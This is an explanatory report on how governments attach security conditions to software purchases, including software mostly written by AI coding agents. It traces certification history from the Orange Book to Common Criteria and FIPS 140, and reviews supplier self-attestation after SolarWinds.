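# Government procurement and the assurance of public software built by AI

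## How does a government attach security conditions to the software it buys?

Government procurement is the process by which public bodies buy goods and services, including a large amount of software, from outside suppliers. Tax offices, hospitals, courts and armies depend on programs that private companies write, host or maintain, and a fault in one of them can expose citizens' records or cut people off from money they are legally owed. Public bodies therefore attach conditions to what they buy. Some conditions govern how a supplier protects its own computers, others cover the contents and testing of the product, and others set who pays when something goes wrong. Suppliers have begun to use AI models to write code, so public buyers now have to ask whether conditions written with human programmers in mind still work for AI-built software. In this report, that term means software in which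 AI models wrote all or most of the code, whether or not the product itself uses AI.

Such conditions aim to provide assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that software has a stated property such as security or correctness. The security engineer Ross Anderson (2008), in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, defined it more narrowly as an estimate of how likely a system is to fail in a particular way, and separated it from evaluation, the work of convincing other people. A purchase needs both because the people who built the software and the people who must trust it work for different organisations. Provenance is the record of who or what wrote the software, which parts it was made from, and how the supplier built it. Validation means checking, by testing, analysis or proof, that the software does what its users need and the law requires. A supplier may have complete provenance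 for a program that does not work, or deliver one that passes its tests but contains parts of unknown origin.

Governments spend large sums on technology. The White House asked Congress for $75.7 billion for IT at civilian federal agencies in fiscal 2027, up from $67.9 billion in 2026, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. The Defense Department requested another $66.1 billion for 2026. Government Technology's *What Will State and Local Government Spend on IT in 2026?* (2026) gives a forecast of $160.2 billion for state and local governments that year, with health and human services the largest item at $44.4 billion. The UK government puts its public-sector technology spending at £26 billion a year. The National Audit Office could find only outside estimates of at least £14 billion for central and devolved government, and its *Government's approach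 to technology suppliers* (2025) notes that ministers had not produced a better number. These totals cover hardware and services as well as software.

### A state benefits system

The running example is an imaginary purchase. A US state agency hires a contractor to build a system that works out who qualifies for food assistance, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health coverage programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The contractor's coding agents, AI models that write, run and revise code with little human typing, produce most of the program. The program relies on open-source packages, which volunteers and companies publish for anyone to reuse, and runs on computers rented from a commercial cloud provider.

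Most of this example is already ordinary. *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) reports that only a handful of states run their own Medicaid eligibility systems. Most of the others pay contractors to build and run them, and the consulting firm Deloitte dominates the business. *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (Digital Government Hub, 2025), based on interviews with 24 leaders in seven states, lists the usual parts of such a system: an online application, a document store, identity checks, links to outside databases of income and citizenship, a generator of letters, screens for caseworkers, and a rules engine. The rules engine holds the eligibility rules as code and applies them to each applicant's data, and a caseworker then reviews the result. Some states still run parts of these systems in COBOL, a programming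 language from 1959, alongside products from Amazon and Microsoft. Deloitte already advertises a platform on which its teams use generative AI to reduce manual coding for government clients. The example goes further by assuming that AI wrote most of the system.

Validation has to cover correctness as well as security, because a benefits system can be secure against attack and still break the law. In 2023, officials discovered that systems in 29 states were checking renewals of Medicaid and the related children's programme by household when they should have checked each person. Hundreds of thousands of children wrongly lost coverage, as did some adults.

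### From specification to maintenance

An agency begins a purchase by writing a specification of what the system must do. The specification lists functions, such as calculating a household's food assistance, and non-functional requirements, such as security, reliability, speed and ease of maintenance. British digital specialists told the National Audit Office that when they put essential non-functional requirements into a procurement, commercial teams could remove them and record the result as "savings". The auditors also contrasted digital programmes with construction, where the supplier does the design. In a digital programme, the department must do much of the design before it signs a contract, because the new system has to work with existing ones, and the officials in charge often underestimate this work.

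When suppliers bid, an agency can require a particular certificate from every bidder or score security as one factor to be weighed against price. The agency has the most leverage just before it awards the contract, while several companies still want the work, but it often has little evidence for choosing between them. The National Audit Office found that very little information about suppliers' past performance was available to inform awards.

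A government makes a supplier's security promises binding by writing them into the contract. US federal agencies draw most of their standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing, which the government is rewriting. In June 2026 the FAR Council (2026), made up of the White House procurement office, the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, sought comments on a rewrite that covers the security provisions. The law firm Wiley explained in *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026) that the proposal would gather these provisions in one place under three headings: sharing information about supply-chain risk, bans on particular products and suppliers, and safeguarding information. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced that officials would also have to review the rules at least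 every four years. One existing clause requires basic protections for federal information on the contractor's own systems, but it does not cover the quality of the code the contractor delivers.

State agencies buy under state law, so the FAR does not bind them. But the federal government pays much of the cost of Medicaid systems and can attach conditions to the money. In October 2026, three Democratic senators asked the federal Medicaid agency to do more of this by setting tougher standards for the contractors.

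A contract binds only those who sign it, so many security clauses include a flowdown, a term that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. In the example, flowdown works well for a firm the contractor hires to test the system. It doesn't reach the open-source packages, whose authors have signed nothing and receive no payment. The cloud provider will usually offer its standard terms. Flowdown may also miss the company behind the coding agents if the contractor subscribes to the model as a tool, like office software, and doesn't treat the company as a subcontractor.

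The agency accepts a delivered system by testing it against the specification, signing for it and releasing payment. The test does not catch errors in the specification itself. If the specification wrongly told programmers to check renewals by household, software that did so would pass.

Permission to operate is separate from acceptance, which is between buyer and supplier. A senior official inside the government decides whether to answer for the risk of running the system. US federal agencies follow the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) from NIST, the federal standards institute. According to passages from it that the software company Rise8 reproduces, an authorising official reviews a package of evidence and decides whether the risk to the organisation, to individuals and to the country is acceptable. Another body can adopt the same package instead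 of assembling its own, which saves work but also spreads any mistake in the original. The Defense Department has moved towards continuous permission for software that changes every few weeks. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes a pathway in which a programme must write test and cybersecurity strategies during a planning phase, then deliver in short cycles of coding, testing and release.

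Maintenance is usually the longest stage, and the code has to change as laws do. In 2025, Congress tied Medicaid coverage for some adults to work. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* reports that Deloitte later estimated two changes to Wisconsin's system would cost nearly $6 million, and the consulting firm Accenture estimated at least $20 million for Iowa's. Each change adds code that did not exist when the agency ran its acceptance tests, so a condition that applies only at delivery covers less of the system every year. The conditions themselves change more slowly. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* notes that clauses already in a federal contract generally stay there until the parties modify the contract, even if the procurement rules change.

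### What the buyer can change

The security conditions an agency can set depend on what it is buying. Commercial off-the-shelf software is a standard product sold to many customers. The agency can compare products, configure the one it picks, refuse it or stop paying for it, but it normally cannot read the source code, alter the design or choose how the company tests. With a bespoke system, which a supplier writes for a single customer, the agency sets the specification and can ask for the source code, design documents, test results and a say in the methods, but it pays the full cost of whatever it asks for. Cloud services give the agency even less control than off-the-shelf software, because the provider can change the product at any time while the agency is using it.

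The benefits system combines all of these. The agency can dictate how the contractor tests the rules engine, and can ask which open-source packages the contractor chose and how it keeps them up to date. It has little control over the inside of the cloud, other than choosing a different one. Even the bespoke part, which the agency owns, may not be fully open to it. Deloitte's Kenneth Smith told KFF Health News that states own the Medicaid technology and direct its operation, saying "They're not Deloitte systems". Yet the Digital Government Hub found that states, as well as the public, can have limited access to the rules databases and algorithms that contractors help to run.

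### The buyer's information problem

A supplier knows much better than the agency reading its bid how carefully it tested its software. Suppose two contractors bid for the benefits system, and one charges more because it has budgeted for an extra year of testing. If the agency cannot see the difference in quality, the cheaper bid wins, and both contractors learn to leave out the extra testing next time. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about.

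Incentives make the problem worse because, as Anderson observed, one party often pays for protection while another bears the risk of failure. In the example, the contractor pays for testing, and a Medicaid patient loses coverage when there are too few tests. Anderson also argued that vendors supply less security than a rational customer would want, and that customers want less than society needs because part of the damage from an insecure machine falls on strangers.

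Expertise inside government would help, but departments often fail to use it when they buy software. Commercial teams in British departments lead most digital purchases, frequently without digital specialists. Several chief digital officers told the National Audit Office that colleagues brought them in only after the contract was signed, or left them out. Outsiders who might judge a system on the public's behalf have trouble seeing even the paperwork. Blodnieks (2026) explained in *Medicaid Eligibility System Vendor Map* that the National Health Law Program, an American advocacy group, had to combine online searches with public records requests to map state contracts for Medicaid eligibility systems.

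### Certification, attestation, disclosure and liability

Governments have mostly responded with four tools. They differ in who produces the evidence, who checks it, and what a false statement costs.

A government can make certification a condition of sale, so that the agency relies on an outside judgement instead of its own. A recognised body certifies that a product, service or supplier meets a published standard, and the agency buys only from the certified list. The benefits agency, for example, might require a certified cloud and never examine the provider's data centres itself. To get a certificate, the supplier gives its documents and product to a third-party assessor, an outside firm that the supplier usually chooses and pays. The arrangement therefore depends on the assessor being stricter than the supplier would like. The assessor examines the evidence, and the recognised body issues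 the certificate. If the evidence turns out to be false, that body can withdraw the certificate and the product comes off the list, so the supplier may lose every public customer at once.

Under self-attestation, the supplier signs a statement that it meets a requirement, and nobody else checks before the sale. This is quick and cheap, and it reaches small companies that could not afford an assessment. Suppliers have reason to be truthful because under US law a company that knowingly makes a false statement to obtain federal money can face fraud claims. The statement's reliability therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the supplier had to check. According to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*, the June 2026 proposals would require federal contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into matters such as banned components, but not to commission audits or seek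 information they do not already hold. A contractor could make such an inquiry honestly and still miss a package that its coding agents had pulled in and nobody had recorded.

With disclosure, the supplier provides facts and leaves the judgement to the buyer. The best-known form is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, which the supplier's build tools can generate. The agency can check the list against newly discovered flaws in open-source packages, or scan the delivered software to see whether the list is complete. An omission may breach the contract, but unless somebody checks, the agency will probably find out only when the missing component causes trouble. Disclosure is least useful to a buyer with no staff to read what the supplier sends.

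Liability does not require evidence at the time of sale. A contract or law determines who bears the loss after a failure, and a supplier that expects to pay has a reason to test its software, in whatever way it thinks best. Investigators, lawyers and courts assemble the evidence afterwards from the supplier's and the agency's records, and a party that falsifies them risks losing the case and further penalties. The difficulty is proving fault. Blodnieks attributes about 100,000 Texans losing Medicaid coverage in three months to errors in a system running Deloitte's software. But state officials and Deloitte staff turn policy into code together, and an earlier KFF Health News investigation found that when things go wrong, it can be hard to tell whose mistake it was. If a coding agent wrote some of the code, it is another possible source of the mistake.

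### When a large buyer can move a market

A security condition in a government contract can also change the software that other customers use. Software is expensive to write, but giving a finished feature to every customer adds almost no cost, while a company that keeps a separate version for public customers has to test and repair both. If the public contract is valuable enough, the company may well build the required feature into its standard product, which hospitals and banks also receive.

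Security conditions work best when public bodies buy together, and both the US and UK governments say they want to. OMB's *Management* (2026), in the president's 2027 budget, promises procurement "as one entity", and the UK government's *Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence* set December 2026 as the date for agreeing a single cloud contract for all of government. Both emphasise lower prices and quicker purchasing, and earlier British agreements with large suppliers also concentrated on volume discounts. Officials could use the same bargaining power to get better testing or fuller provenance information, but they would then have less of it to use on price.

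Even a united government may be too small a customer to impose security conditions on its suppliers. Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide IT spending of $6.37 trillion for 2026, and the US federal figures for that year, civilian and defence together, come to roughly 2% of that. Anderson argued that in the 2000s a million government computer users could not expect to impose their wishes on 500 million users of Windows and Office. The American public sector has a larger share of its domestic market. Forrester's *The US Government Tech Market Enters A New Phase Of Change* put all levels of government, including staff costs, at 12.3% of US technology spending in 2026, but that share is spread over thousands of separate buyers. In cloud services, these buyers face three companies with over 60% of the world market, and the National Audit Office described such global providers as bigger than governments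 themselves. Britain had 15 officials to manage relations with its 19 largest digital suppliers, too few to verify in any depth that those companies were doing what they had promised.

Governments are the only customers for benefits systems, but each state deals with its own contractor alone and can hardly leave after a few years. Georgia's agreement with Deloitte, signed in 2014, had reached $528 million by January 2023, The Texas Tribune reported, and state officials later concluded that the system lacked flexibility and limited their ability to protect data and reduce benefit errors. In March 2026 the New Hampshire Department of Information Technology (2026) asked for approval to extend an eligibility-system contract without competition, partly to make changes that federal law required. Officials explained that the company already maintained the system and could be expected to deliver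 on time. An agency in that position can still write a new security condition into the amendment, but it has no other bidder to turn to if the contractor refuses or demands a high price.

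## Did buying only certified products make public systems more secure?

The US government has the longest experience of requiring products to be certified before it buys them. Defence officials began rating commercial operating systems in the 1980s, and agencies that handled national security information later had to buy rated ones. An international scheme, in which commercial laboratories tested the products, then replaced this system. Basic security features became standard over these years. But the government got very few of the highly secure products it had hoped for, and researchers have kept finding serious flaws in products with good certificates.

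### The Ware Report and the Orange Book

In the 1960s, US defence agencies processed classified data on computers in locked vaults. Newer machines let many people work at once, possibly including some without security clearance, so the Defense Department asked a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation how to protect classified data on them. The task force's 1970 study became known as the Ware Report. Its members concluded that no technology of the time could protect such data on a machine open to uncleared users, according to Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Lipner took part in much of this history and later ran Microsoft's secure development programme.

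Ware's group wanted the agency in charge of a system to have experts inspect and test it. The group proposed three kinds of certification, which Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) quote in *How Certification Systems Fail*. Design certification would establish that a product's safeguards worked as intended. Installation certification would establish that those safeguards were running at a particular site and that staff procedures there supported them. Recertification would periodically repeat some of this work.

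For most of the 1970s, the Defense Department paid contractors to develop secure systems. Marvin Schaefer recalled in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that special-purpose systems became hard to maintain once manufacturers dropped the hardware and the developers moved on. Late in the decade, officials decided to write criteria and have commercial companies build products to meet them. In August 1983 a new centre at the National Security Agency, where Schaefer was chief scientist, published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which most people called the Orange Book, after its cover.

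The Orange Book had seven classes. Each class above D included the requirements of those below it.

| Class | What the product had to do |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing: this class was for products that failed to reach a higher one |
| C1 | Make users log in and let them restrict who else can open their files |
| C2 | Record what each person does, and clear old data from storage before reusing it |
| B1 | Label data (Secret, for example) and enforce rules about the labels that users cannot override |
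| B2 | Apply those rules to everything users can reach, and deal with hidden channels through which data could leak |
| B3 | Keep the security code in a separate core, small enough for people to analyse |
| A1 | Meet the B3 requirements with a design that the developers have verified by formal mathematical methods |

The lower rating classes mostly add features, and the higher ones increasingly demand assurance that those features work. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) illustrates the difference with two picnic tables that look identical, although only one is made of treated timber. Evaluators could not test every case or prove a whole program correct, so they relied on indirect evidence such as design documents and good development practices. A product with fewer documents would probably get a lower rating than an identical one with more.

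There were only a few classes so that procurement officers could use them. Some experts wanted developers to choose requirements from a menu to suit each use. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, replied that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but could not judge competing technical designs. They needed a list of products and a minimum class to ask for.

A company that wanted a rating applied to the centre, which charged nothing. A team of government staff and researchers from federally funded centres studied the product and decided whether it met the requirements for the class. If it did, the centre added it to a public list. Disputes over wording badly slowed evaluations. Schaefer found that even the people who wrote the criteria often disagreed about what their terms meant, so evaluators wrote formal interpretations, which took weeks to years and always seemed to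 add requirements. By the mid-1980s evaluators also wanted detailed design documents for the lower classes. Lipner reports that companies hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, while their own programmers did not work from them. By the end of a long evaluation, the company was selling a version several releases newer than the rated one.

Companies also found the results hard to predict. The centre's first draft had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of C2, but in 1984 the centre rated it C1. Lipner remembers the problem as RACF's failure to clear old data from reused storage, while Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, says the problem was that customers could switch off the activity log.

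### "C2 by '92"

By 1990 the centre had rated few products. Multics and SCOMP, both from Honeywell, were the only general-purpose operating systems rated B2 or higher. Three products had reached B1, and companies had completed 12 evaluations at C2, some for successive versions of the same product. Few customers wanted the higher classes. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security product that year because the market was too small, and IBM gave away a B2 version of the Xenix operating system instead of continuing to sell it.

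Public buyers were partly responsible. Schaefer describes a procurement officer who would not let the Air Force ask for a B2 system because only Multics could qualify, which made the requirement anticompetitive. If buyers cannot ask for a class until several products have reached it, companies have little reason to build the second product. Many other buyers demanded A1 where B1 would have been enough, and at least one asked for A2, a class dropped from earlier drafts as beyond the state of the art. The centre could not persuade its own director and most of its office chiefs to use products from its list.

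In 1987 a federal committee set a lower target, requiring agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems within five years, a policy known as "C2 by '92". Lipner's figures show 20 completed evaluations in the seven years to 1990 and 39 in the four years from 1992 to 1995, with a peak of 17 in 1994. Some were repeat evaluations of new versions, but the rise is still large. Most major companies had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and an agency could hardly buy one that had not been.

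The features that C2 required, such as file permissions and activity logs, are now common in operating systems. Companies put them into their standard products, so private customers got them too. Lipner leaves open whether the companies would have added them without the policy, and nobody can test this.

Buying only certified products did not lead to high assurance. The centre had expected companies to move up from C2 to B1 and beyond, but after the change of policy no company started a new product aimed at B2 or above. Commercial customers did not want labels they couldn't override. In a Navy experiment with secure messaging, a system built on such rules was almost unusable. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, because the government was too small a market to change how companies built software and few customers valued the specific changes it asked for. Schaefer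 still defends the criteria and the small number of classes, and blames slow, overcautious evaluation for driving companies away. Both explanations are consistent with the figures. The 1987 policy worked for features that a company could add to an existing product, but a B3 system needed a different design, and too few customers would pay for one.

### Certification by commercial laboratories

The American centre accepted only US companies, so other countries set up their own schemes and many products had to be evaluated twice. In 1999 governments agreed on a replacement, the Common Criteria. More than thirty countries now recognise its certificates, and US agencies must buy certified products for national security systems. The supplier writes a "security target", which states what part of the product it wants evaluated and what that part does. An accredited commercial laboratory checks these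 claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Certificates traditionally carried an assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. Patel (2026), who used to evaluate products at an American laboratory, says in *SoK* that the process takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A separate US and Canadian programme uses the FIPS 140 standard to certify cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. US federal agencies must use certified modules to encrypt federal data. A state agency buying the benefits system could put the same requirement in its contract.

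Murdoch and colleagues compared both schemes with the Ware Report and found that some of its lessons had been lost. Ware's group had assumed that a system would be evaluated by experts working for the agency that would rely on it, and under the Orange Book the National Security Agency evaluated products. Under the Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the supplier chooses and pays a laboratory to do the evaluation. Governments can withdraw the licence of a laboratory that is too lenient, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where this had happened. Strict laboratories complained that they lost business.

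One example is the Ingenico i3300, a card terminal with a keypad for customers' PINs. Its makers advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, which required it to resist devices that record PINs. But an attacker could record PINs and card details by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire that carried them unencrypted. The recording device would fit in a compartment at the back of the terminal. When researchers asked for the certification report, they were refused, and they could not find out which laboratory had done the work. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal for a British banking association, but no government body had reviewed the result or issued a certificate. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when nobody checks the laboratory than of how the full scheme performs. It also shows how easily a buyer can mistake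 an evaluated product for a certified one.

### Certified parts in an uncertified system

Suppliers often certify only part of a system because certification is expensive. But a system can be insecure even when its certified parts work as promised, which is known as the composition problem. In 1970, Ware's group warned that tests might not show whether the boundary between certified and uncertified parts would hold.

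Banks stored encryption keys in the IBM 4758, whose hardware had passed FIPS 140 at level 4, the highest. Layers of wire mesh, epoxy and sensors protected the device against anyone who tried to open it. But the evaluation did not cover the IBM software that decided which operations a user could perform on the keys, and an attacker could get the keys out through that software without opening the device.

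The attack exploited a feature meant to keep the device compatible with older systems. An old encryption method called DES used a 56-bit key, short enough for an attacker to find by trying every possibility. The stronger triple-DES used two such keys, *L* and *R*, to turn a message *P* into a ciphertext *C*:

*C* = E<sub>*L*</sub>(D<sub>*R*</sub>(E<sub>*L*</sub>(*P*)))

Here E means encrypt and D means decrypt. If *L* and *R* are the same, the decryption cancels the first encryption and leaves ordinary DES. IBM's software refused to export a strong key under the protection of a weak one. But it did not tie the two halves of a key together, which allowed the following attack:

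1. The attacker asked the device for two weak keys and found their values by brute force, which took two days in 2001.
2. The attacker joined one half from each into a new key. Its halves were different, so the device treated it as strong.
3. The attacker told the device to export its other keys encrypted under the new one, and then decrypted them all.

Murdoch and colleagues noted that there was still no general method for reasoning about systems made from parts of differing trustworthiness. The benefits system would be such a system. Even if the agency bought certified encryption and a certified cloud service, the uncertified rules engine could still show one family's records to another or deny food assistance to people who qualify.

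A flaw in a certified part can also spread to every product that contains it. In 2017 researchers published ROCA, a flaw in how a software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated keys, which let attackers work out private keys. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, connected the flaw directly to 16 Common Criteria certificates and found 119 others that referred to those. Estonia's identity cards used the same library in a different certified chip. An Austrian company sent EU governments a notice in June 2017, but the notice named other products, and the cards' certificates had not given officials a usable record of what was inside. The Estonian government learned that its cards were affected only in September, shortly before an election with online voting.

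### Certified designs in real installations

Certification under the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria covers a product's design but not how a buyer has installed it, which Ware's group had treated as a separate certification. A design certificate also rests on assumptions about the product's surroundings, which can be optimistic. The certification report for one network camera stated that attackers had no chance of connecting a malicious device to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection.

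Even a careful buyer may have trouble running a product in the configuration that was tested. Patel explains that the instructions for the certified configuration usually sit in a separate supplement, which many administrators never learn about. Evaluators who follow a supplier's instructions sometimes get so lost that they have to reset the device and start again. Other administrators set the product up correctly but later change a setting to support an old machine, and nothing alerts them that the certificate no longer applies.

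People affected by a certified system may not see the certificate's limits either. Murdoch and colleagues describe banks that cited certification as evidence that customers were at fault in card fraud disputes, while often withholding the certification reports. Someone who loses Medicaid coverage could face the same difficulty if an agency cited a certificate as proof that its software was right.

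### The case for certification, and narrower tests

Defenders of these schemes reasonably reply that the laboratory only recommends a result, and a government body makes the decision. Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for replacing a single government evaluator with a market of laboratories. Patel adds that a certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against a stated list of requirements. On this view, the IBM 4758's certificate was accurate, and the mistake was to read it as covering the whole device. That answers the charge that the evaluators were wrong, but it doesn't help a procurement officer who sees only the word "certified".

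Evaluation also catches real faults before a product is sold. Patel describes a supplier that lists twelve encryption options, of which the evaluator finds only nine, and a device that accepts a security certificate the evaluator has deliberately broken. He generalised these examples from practice and gives no figures for how often such faults occur.

By the late 1990s, independent researchers were showing that evaluated products stood up to attack no better than others. Governments responded by testing less, but more precisely. Lipner reports that the Common Criteria countries eventually decided that examining whole products and all their design documents in detail brought no benefit. In 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems did not justify its cost. It now relies on protection profiles. Each profile lists the security functions that one type of product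 must have and the tests a laboratory must run on them. A product must match its profile exactly, and American certificates no longer carry assurance levels.

A buyer can now compare two certified firewalls, because both have passed the same tests. Suppliers can run the published tests themselves before paying a laboratory. But Patel points out that the tests check one requirement at a time, so they can miss a fault that appears only when two features interact. To search for vulnerabilities, the laboratory only looks up publicly known flaws and tries the attacks they suggest, assuming an attacker has limited time and ordinary equipment. If the supplier has not disclosed that the product contains an outdated library, the laboratory will not know to look up its flaws.

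### Counting flaws in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how certified products had fared. Their software collected the public records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and matched product names and versions against the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The researchers checked 100 of the matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

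The researchers found known vulnerabilities in products covered by 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, about 7% of the total. That figure makes certified products look safer than the evidence allows, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database and could not detect flaws in the rest. Roughly half of the matched certificates had a known vulnerability. Smartcard makers rarely report flaws to the database, so the researchers left smartcards out of most of the analysis. The count could also be too high, because the software included flaws in parts of a product that the certificate did not cover and could not tell whether the supplier had already applied a patch.

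The researchers also tested whether stricter evaluation was associated with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when two things are unrelated. A product's assurance level had a correlation of −0.02 with its number of vulnerabilities. The correlation with their average severity was −0.28, so products with higher assurance levels tended to have less serious vulnerabilities. Six of the nine specific requirements they examined, including independent testing and vulnerability assessment, had correlations with severity between −0.24 and −0.35. The researchers call these relationships strong, though most statisticians would call them modest.

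This is some evidence in favour of rigorous evaluation, but companies that pay for a high level may be more careful to begin with. The study had no matched group of uncertified products, so it cannot show how much certification itself helped. The researchers compared the kinds of flaw with those in an earlier study of open-source projects and found them similar, with memory errors and failures to check input among the most common.

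They also read 25 official updates to certificates whose products had developed known vulnerabilities. One supplier had left the vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual so that it stayed switched off. Another took three years to fix three flaws that were public before the product was first certified. Several suppliers argued that the flaw lay outside the certified part and put their reasoning in a confidential document. *Chain of trust* (2024), which traced references between certificates, found that some suppliers had narrowed what was certified after someone discovered a flaw, instead of fixing it and seeking a new certificate. These suppliers stay on the list, but their buyers' products are as vulnerable as before.

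### What a patch does to a certificate

A certificate covers an exact version, so an administrator must either install a security patch and run an uncertified version, or wait for the new version to be certified and keep running software with a known hole. The Orange Book centre met this problem early and created a programme for carrying ratings over to new versions, but during Schaefer's time there its staff never agreed on how to apply it at B2 and above. The Common Criteria has a similar process for minor changes, but Patel objects that it moves far more slowly than the attackers who exploit new flaws.

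Officials in charge of FIPS 140 now strongly recommend installing a patch before the patched version is certified. The old version keeps its certificate in the meantime, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated December 2026), and officials ask suppliers to send the patched version to a laboratory quickly for a shortened review. According to Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018), an industry group worked for two years to get this shorter review, which NIST added in May 2018.

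FedRAMP (2025), the federal programme that reviews cloud services, went further and adopted a policy of generally preferring a patched module without a certificate to a certified one with known flaws. Providers may follow an "update stream", installing each patch as it is released, but must keep evidence that major new versions are submitted to NIST's programme within six months of release. Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes a widely used cryptography library, began offering an update stream for its certified modules in August 2025 and cited the policy as the reason. Under FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), cloud services in the strictest of four classes must use certified modules or their update streams, those in the next class should, and those in the other two may.

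Long queues make it harder to insist on certificates. NIST moved all remaining certificates under the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list in September 2026. Two months earlier, FedRAMP (2026) counted 285 modules under review for the new version and 234 still in laboratory testing, while 614 suppliers had finished. A cloud provider whose new module was still in the queue could switch to a different certified module, keep the old one, or use the new one before it was certified. FedRAMP told providers to record either of the last two choices as an open vulnerability and said it would not help them decide.

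These rules were written for products that change every few weeks or months. The contractor's coding agents could change the benefits system every day. Patel considers software that suppliers update daily or weekly and concludes that a months-long evaluation would certify a version nobody runs any more. He raises two alternatives. A laboratory could certify the process that produces the software and test a sample of versions, or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Neither is ready for a certification scheme to use. From the first, the agency would learn how the contractor works but little about today's version. The second would bring back the composition problem.

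FedRAMP's update streams are only a partial model. They make sense because a patch often doesn't change the tested encryption functions, so most of the original evidence still applies. FedRAMP clarified in October 2026 that new algorithms added in an update do not qualify. But if an agent rewrites the part of the rules engine that calculates income, the earlier tests of that part provide little evidence about the new version.

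One part of the FIPS system already keeps up with software releases. NIST runs a server that tests encryption algorithms automatically, and suppliers connected to it can test every new version. This is possible because each algorithm has a published definition, from which NIST can work out the correct output in advance. The benefits agency could run a similar test on each day's version of the rules engine, but someone would first have to work out the correct decision for a large and varied set of households.

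## How much is a supplier's own statement about its security worth?

A signed statement is much cheaper than a certificate, and one signature can cover every later version of a product. From 2022 until January 2026, US policy required federal agencies to collect such statements from companies whose software they used, but the companies usually did not have to attach evidence. Defence contractors have been reporting on their own security for longer, and outsiders who checked those reports often found them to be wrong.

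### From SolarWinds to a signed form

In 2020, attackers compromised Orion, network management software made by SolarWinds. The US government later blamed Russian intelligence. The attackers planted a program on the machines that built Orion, and it swapped a source file for a malicious one during the build. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as an ordinary update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers went on to break into at least nine federal agencies. Inspecting SolarWinds' stored source code would not have revealed the attack, because the malicious file was present only during the build.

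In May 2021 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), which directed NIST to write guidance on secure development and OMB to make agencies follow it. NIST produced the Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218), which groups its practices under four headings: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. The government used the framework for compliance, although Allan Friedman, who led work on software transparency at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, later called it "a solid tool" that was "not designed for compliance or measurement", as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

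In September 2022, the White House budget director, Shalanda Young, told agencies to use outside software only if its producer attested to following NIST's practices. Her memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), covered operating systems, applications, cloud services and products containing software. It applied to software written after the memorandum was issued and to older products once they had a major new version. Agencies had 270 days to collect statements for critical software and a year for the rest.

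They missed both dates. In June 2023, two days before the first deadline, OMB issued a second memorandum, M-23-16, which postponed collection until CISA's standard form was ready. It also made clear that the duty fell on the company producing the finished product, as the law firm Covington explains on its blog Inside Government Contracts. CISA was supposed to write the form within 120 days, but the White House approved it only in March 2024, according to MeriTalk. The form was therefore in use for less than two years before the mandate ended.

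### What the signatory promised

CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) required a signature from the supplier's chief executive, or from an employee with authority to bind the company. The signatory stated that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently followed four practices:

1. It builds software in secure environments. Among other things, it keeps those environments separate, logs who and what can access them, requires multi-factor authentication and watches for intrusions.
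2. It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable.
3. It maintains provenance for its own code and for third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible".
4. It checks for vulnerabilities before each release, has a policy for dealing with those it finds, and lets outsiders report others.

The first practice addresses the SolarWinds attack most directly. But a SolarWinds executive might have signed such a form honestly in the summer of 2020. Signatories can only attest to what they know, and the intruders had taken care to stay hidden, so the company did not discover them until December.

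All four promises concern how the supplier works, not the finished product. A supplier could truthfully sign the form and still ship software with serious flaws, as long as it ran its checks and had a policy for handling the results. The form also did not cover whether the software does its job. The contractor for the benefits system could follow every practice and still deliver a rules engine that wrongly checks Medicaid renewals by household.

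CISA weakened the wording on provenance in its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*. In the November 2023 draft, the supplier promised without qualification to maintain provenance. The final version added "to the greatest extent feasible". There is a practical reason for the change, since large products can contain decades-old code whose authors left long ago. But CISA did not define provenance in the form or give a test of what was feasible, so each supplier could decide how much to record.

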